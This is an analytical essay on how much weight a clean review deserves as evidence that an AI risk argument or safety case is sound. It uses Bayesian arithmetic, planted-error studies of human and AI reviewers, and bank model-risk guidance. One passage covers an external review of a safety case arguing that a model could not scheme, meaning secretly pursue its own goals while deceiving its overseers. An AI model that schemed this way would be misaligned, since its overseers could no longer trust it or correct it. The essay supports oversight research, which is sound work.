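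Three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and describes reviewers with expertise, independence and organisational standing. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. So effective challenge is a useful idea to borrow, but American banking guidance does not apply it to the systems that most AI risk arguments are about.

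The supervisors assume that competent reviewers can find a model's limits, but banks can usually check a model against outcomes too. In 2011 the agencies told banks to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its results with what happened. Suppose a bank's model estimates the loss that its traders should exceed on only 1% of days. In 250 trading days the bank expects two or three losses above that estimate. If it has ten, something is probably wrong with the model, even if every reviewer approved it. Nobody can count failures this way to test an argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe.

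The agencies knew that banks would sometimes lack the data to validate a model before using it. They told banks to document the gap, tell managers and users about it, and reduce the danger with other controls. They also warned that agreement between two models could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

### The arithmetic of a clean review

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of 100 arguments contain a serious flaw, and that a reviewer objects to 60% of the flawed arguments (the hit rate) and 20% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). The reviewer then passes 12 flawed arguments and 56 sound ones, so a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 18% (12 of 68).

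In general, if p is the share of arguments that are flawed, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

P(flaw | clean review) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If a reviewer objects to a fraction h of flawed arguments and a fraction f of sound ones, a review that finds no error multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − h)/(1 − f). With h = 0.6 and f = 0.2, this is 0.4/0.8, so the odds halve. If the two rates are equal, the odds don't change. For example, a reviewer who objects to half of all arguments, whether flawed or sound, catches half of the flawed ones, but if the chance of a flaw was 30% before the review, it is still 30% after the reviewer finds no error.

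Raising the hit rate makes a clean review stronger evidence that an argument is sound than eliminating false alarms does. If the reviewer never objected to a sound argument but caught no more flaws, a clean review would still leave a 15% chance of a flaw. If the hit rate rose to 80% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, the chance would be 10%. False alarms matter more when the reviewer does object. In the example, the reviewer objects to 32 arguments, 14 of which are sound, so a manager who rejected all 32 would discard a lot of good work.

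A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. The table shows the chance of a flaw after several clean reviews in three situations. In the middle one, a third of the flaws are of a kind that nobody in the field notices. Reviewers object to arguments with those flaws no more often than to sound ones. They object to 80% of arguments with other flaws, so they still object to 60% of flawed arguments overall.

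| Clean reviews | Reviewers err independently | A third of flaws are invisible to all | Reviewers always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Two | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Three | 5% | 13% | 18% |

If some flaws are invisible to every reviewer, adding reviewers who find no error cannot bring the chance that the argument is flawed below 12.5%. Averaging people's judgments has a similar limit, because it does not remove an error they share.

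The result also depends on how many arguments were flawed before review. If 60% were, a clean review from the same reviewer would leave a 43% chance of a flaw. There is some reason to assume a high starting rate, based on studies of safety cases. These are documented arguments, written by engineers in several industries, that a system is acceptably safe. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Holloway and Knight) examined three industrial safety cases and found frequent fallacies. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Three cases are a small sample, and a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion.

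The chance of an undetected flaw weakens arguments that a risk is very small. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but the true chance is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 1 in 3,300. One review that finds no error lowers it to about 1 in 5,700, and a second, independent one to about 1 in 10,000. That is still about a hundred times the risk the developer claimed, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The same arithmetic applies to an argument that disaster is almost certain, since a flaw could mean that the estimate is far too high.

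### How often reviewers find errors

One way to measure reviewers' hit rate is to plant errors in a document and count how many they find. In one study, a medical journal gave its reviewers three papers containing nine major errors each. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they found an average of 2.6, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one or none. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which researchers added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

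A reviewer who finds 2.6 of nine errors on average has about a 29% chance of noticing any particular one. If an argument has a 30% chance of containing one serious flaw, and this reviewer objects to 20% of sound arguments, a review that finds no error lowers the chance of a flaw only to 28%. The 20% figure comes from the invented example, but even with no false alarms the chance would be 23%.

AI reviewers now do better than that on similar tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93, so they miss partly different errors. But their misses overlap more than they would by chance. If the eleven systems whose scores Litvak lists had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed a given error only about once in 6,500 times, so together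 they should have caught all 100.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Human reviewers also miss omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Readers apparently notice a wrong sentence more easily than a missing one.

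Litvak did not measure false alarms, and he checked only some of the errors and scoring by hand. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven matched planted errors. A reviewer like that will almost never report no errors, so somebody has to work out which comments matter.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave AI reviewing systems both the altered and the clean copies. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, a reviewing system they had built, caught 71% of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61%. For most systems, the false-positive rate was below 10%. That seems to be the share of a system's points that were wrong, not the share of sound papers it wrongly criticised. If a reviewer makes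 30 points about a paper, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false objection is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

### How AI risk arguments differ from the tests

Whether these rates apply to an AI risk argument depends on how closely it resembles the tasks in the experiments on planted errors, debate, hidden profiles and competing hypotheses.

| Feature | Typical experiment | AI risk argument | Likely effect on the hit rate |
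|---|---|---|---|
| Known options | Experimenters often supply two to four answers | Reviewers must think of the alternatives | Lower |
| Evidence on the page | Decisive facts are in a text or with the participants | Some facts are in private records, and some don't exist yet | Lower, but less so if reviewers see the records |
| Checkable steps | Many steps have a right answer that someone can look up or calculate | Some do, but others are forecasts or judgments | Lower overall, about the same for the checkable steps |
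| Shared assumptions | Experimenters know which belief is wrong and can recruit people who doubt it | Authors and reviewers often come from the same small field | Lower |
| Incentives | Participants rarely have a stake in the answer | Reviewers may need the developer's goodwill, or may have publicly taken a side | Lower for a dependent reviewer, higher for an opponent |
| A missing hypothesis | The truth is usually among the options | The real danger may be one that nobody has described | Much lower |

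The evidence problem is partly one of access. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that peer reviewers seldom see the data or code behind a study, so they can't check the most important parts of the analysis. AI developers may also want to withhold information from outside evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Access doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find a mistake, but in METR's case the company's records settled a question about training that the report alone could not.

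A fresh reader can't notice a conflict with something the document never mentions. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment with 47 software design documents. The researchers planted some defects that were visible in the text and others that conflicted only with requirements from an earlier conversation. They expected reviewers who hadn't seen the conversation to miss the second kind, and treated a low detection rate for those defects as a check that the experiment was working properly. Reviewers of a safety report are in the same position if staff discussed a worry but left it out of the report.

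Incentives affect false alarms too. An opponent of the developer will probably object to more arguments, both flawed and sound, and may do so for reasons that reveal little about their quality. A developer's own staff have the opposite problem. The 2011 bank guidance warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A company that wants to release a product may likewise question a worrying test more closely than a reassuring one.

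Outside reviewers' time and expertise should raise the hit rate. They may have weeks or months, whereas many experimental judges spent minutes on a question. Specialists can also ask for more tests, which a participant reading a planted error can't do. These advantages might make up for some of the difficulties with access and judgment, but they would help much less with a missing hypothesis or an assumption that every specialist shares. The hit rate for a complete AI risk argument is therefore probably lower than the best results on planted errors, though nobody can say by how much.

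### Errors a challenge can catch, and errors it probably can't

A competent reviewer has a good chance of catching wrong arithmetic, a contradiction between two sections, or a conclusion that the stated evidence doesn't support. In the astrophysics test, both Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught about 80% of the planted numerical errors and about 75% of the mathematical ones.

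Reviewers have also found unsupported steps in a real AI safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals while deceiving the people who oversee it). The reviewers first checked the argument against a standard format that connects claims, arguments and evidence. Two team members then took different branches of the argument, searched every element for "defeaters" (reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate), and criticised each other's work.

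The reviewers found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, unresolved doubts, and steps that didn't explain why the evidence supported the claim. A careful reader can find all of these without knowing what the model will do. These flaws show that the argument had not established its conclusion, but they don't show that the model could scheme. Finding so many also suggests that a clean review of a long safety case ought to be rare, and an organisation that gets one should ask how hard the reviewers looked.

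Omitted published evidence is harder to catch, because reviewers have to know the literature or search it. In the astrophysics test, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught only 18% of errors about what other papers had found. Skepthical, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47%. Retrieval gave it no advantage on the machine learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already knew that literature better.

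Errors that reviewers could catch often survive because nobody checks for them. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* combined 27 studies and estimated that about 12% of references were seriously wrong about the work they cited. Anyone could have found those mistakes by reading the cited work. A review that finds no error is good evidence on such points only if the reviewers record which ones they checked.

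Most reviewers will probably miss an assumption that their whole field shares. Before 2008, many people who built and reviewed American mortgage models did not seriously allow for a nationwide fall in house prices. A reviewer could have checked every calculation and still passed the model. Likewise, if nobody has imagined a way that an AI system could fail, the author has no reason to mention it and reviewers have no step to mark as wrong.

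Review may catch some of these errors. The pre-mortem teams named rare problems in the torpedo plan, but the researchers already knew what had gone wrong. If someone names a new way for AI to cause a disaster, the panel has to decide whether it is plausible without a finished project to compare it to.

### Is a review worth requiring anyway?

A review that misses most of the deepest errors can still be worthwhile if it is cheap and finds other errors. Litvak's best AI system cost about 30 cents a paper, and a commercial service that found errors the others missed cost about $50. Human reviewers cost far more, and someone has to sort the useful comments from the rest. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models on safety cases and similar documents, and found that they could help but sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to use. Even so, the expense of finding a wrong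 calculation is tiny compared with the harm of releasing a dangerous system because of it.

Reviews also leave a record. An author who has to answer a written objection can't easily claim later that nobody raised it, and outsiders can see which objections changed the argument. A record that gives only the conclusion "no serious problems" is much less useful.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker. People may write more carefully if they expect a challenge, and *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* presents simulations in which occasional audits improve the quality of science. But real researchers may not respond as the simulated ones do. The researchers who wrote those medical papers presumably expected peer review, yet about one in eight of their references was seriously wrong. Deterrence probably works best for errors that authors know someone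 will look for.

The case for pooling facts is stronger, as long as someone in the group has the missing fact. A review by a developer's engineers, outside security experts and people who study misuse is more likely to include that person than a review by three specialists from the same laboratory.

The main argument against requiring a review is that people will trust the result too much. Every safety practitioner interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) named review as a way to gain confidence, but one worried that people in the field trust peer review more than they should. That worry is an opinion, and it doesn't show how much officials overrate reviews that find no error.

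Overestimating how many flaws a reviewer catches could lead to a worse decision than having no review. Suppose an official will approve a release only if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is below 10%. Before the review the chance is 30%, so she would refuse. A reviewer who catches 60% of flaws then finds none. The chance falls to 18%, so she should still refuse. But if she believes that the reviewer catches 95% of flaws, she calculates a chance of about 3% and approves.

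A review that finds no error is only weak evidence that an argument is sound, which is a reason to change how organisations use reviews, not to abandon them. Without a review, officials miss the errors it would have caught. Officials who overrate a clean result can learn to give it less weight, though it may be hard to persuade them, especially when colleagues are keen to go ahead. The exception is a review done only to reassure the public, which would be worse than no review.

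### What the evidence implies for the design of a review

An organisation that adds a second reviewer should choose someone likely to make different mistakes, which matters more than a reputation for expertise. A person from the same team with the same training may add almost nothing. Someone who sincerely rejects the argument's main assumption is probably a better choice than a colleague assigned to attack it. As with averaging judgments, the reviewers should record their views before they talk.

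Reviewers should separate the steps they can check from those they can only judge, because a single verdict on the whole argument hides the difference. To check a step, they need the records, and tools help too. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without the ability to run code and look things up. It caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers with these tools and 79% without them. For steps that depend on judgment, such as whether a test resembles real use, the report should give the range of the reviewers' estimates and their reasons.

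Because omissions are easy to miss, it makes sense to have reviewers list what a sound argument would need to contain before they read the one under review. The evidence for this is thin. The guide to reviewing randomised trials describes an experiment that suggested, but did not prove, that an extra review based on reporting guidelines might improve papers slightly. Training reviewers seems less promising, because training and mentoring schemes have had little effect, according to *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*.

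A review also needs consequences. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. An AI developer could likewise delay a release by default while an objection is unresolved, and let a named executive overrule the objection in writing. This would give reviewers influence without letting a single false alarm block a release. Reviewers should also be able to publish their conclusions without the developer's permission.

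The bank supervisors' advice about models that nobody can validate fits AI risk arguments better than their advice about validation. A developer that can't test its main claim should say so and limit the damage if the claim is wrong, for example by restricting who can use the system, watching for early signs of failure and keeping the ability to withdraw it. A clean review might justify relaxing some safeguards on the points that the reviewers checked, but it gives little reason to relax those that guard against failures nobody has thought of.
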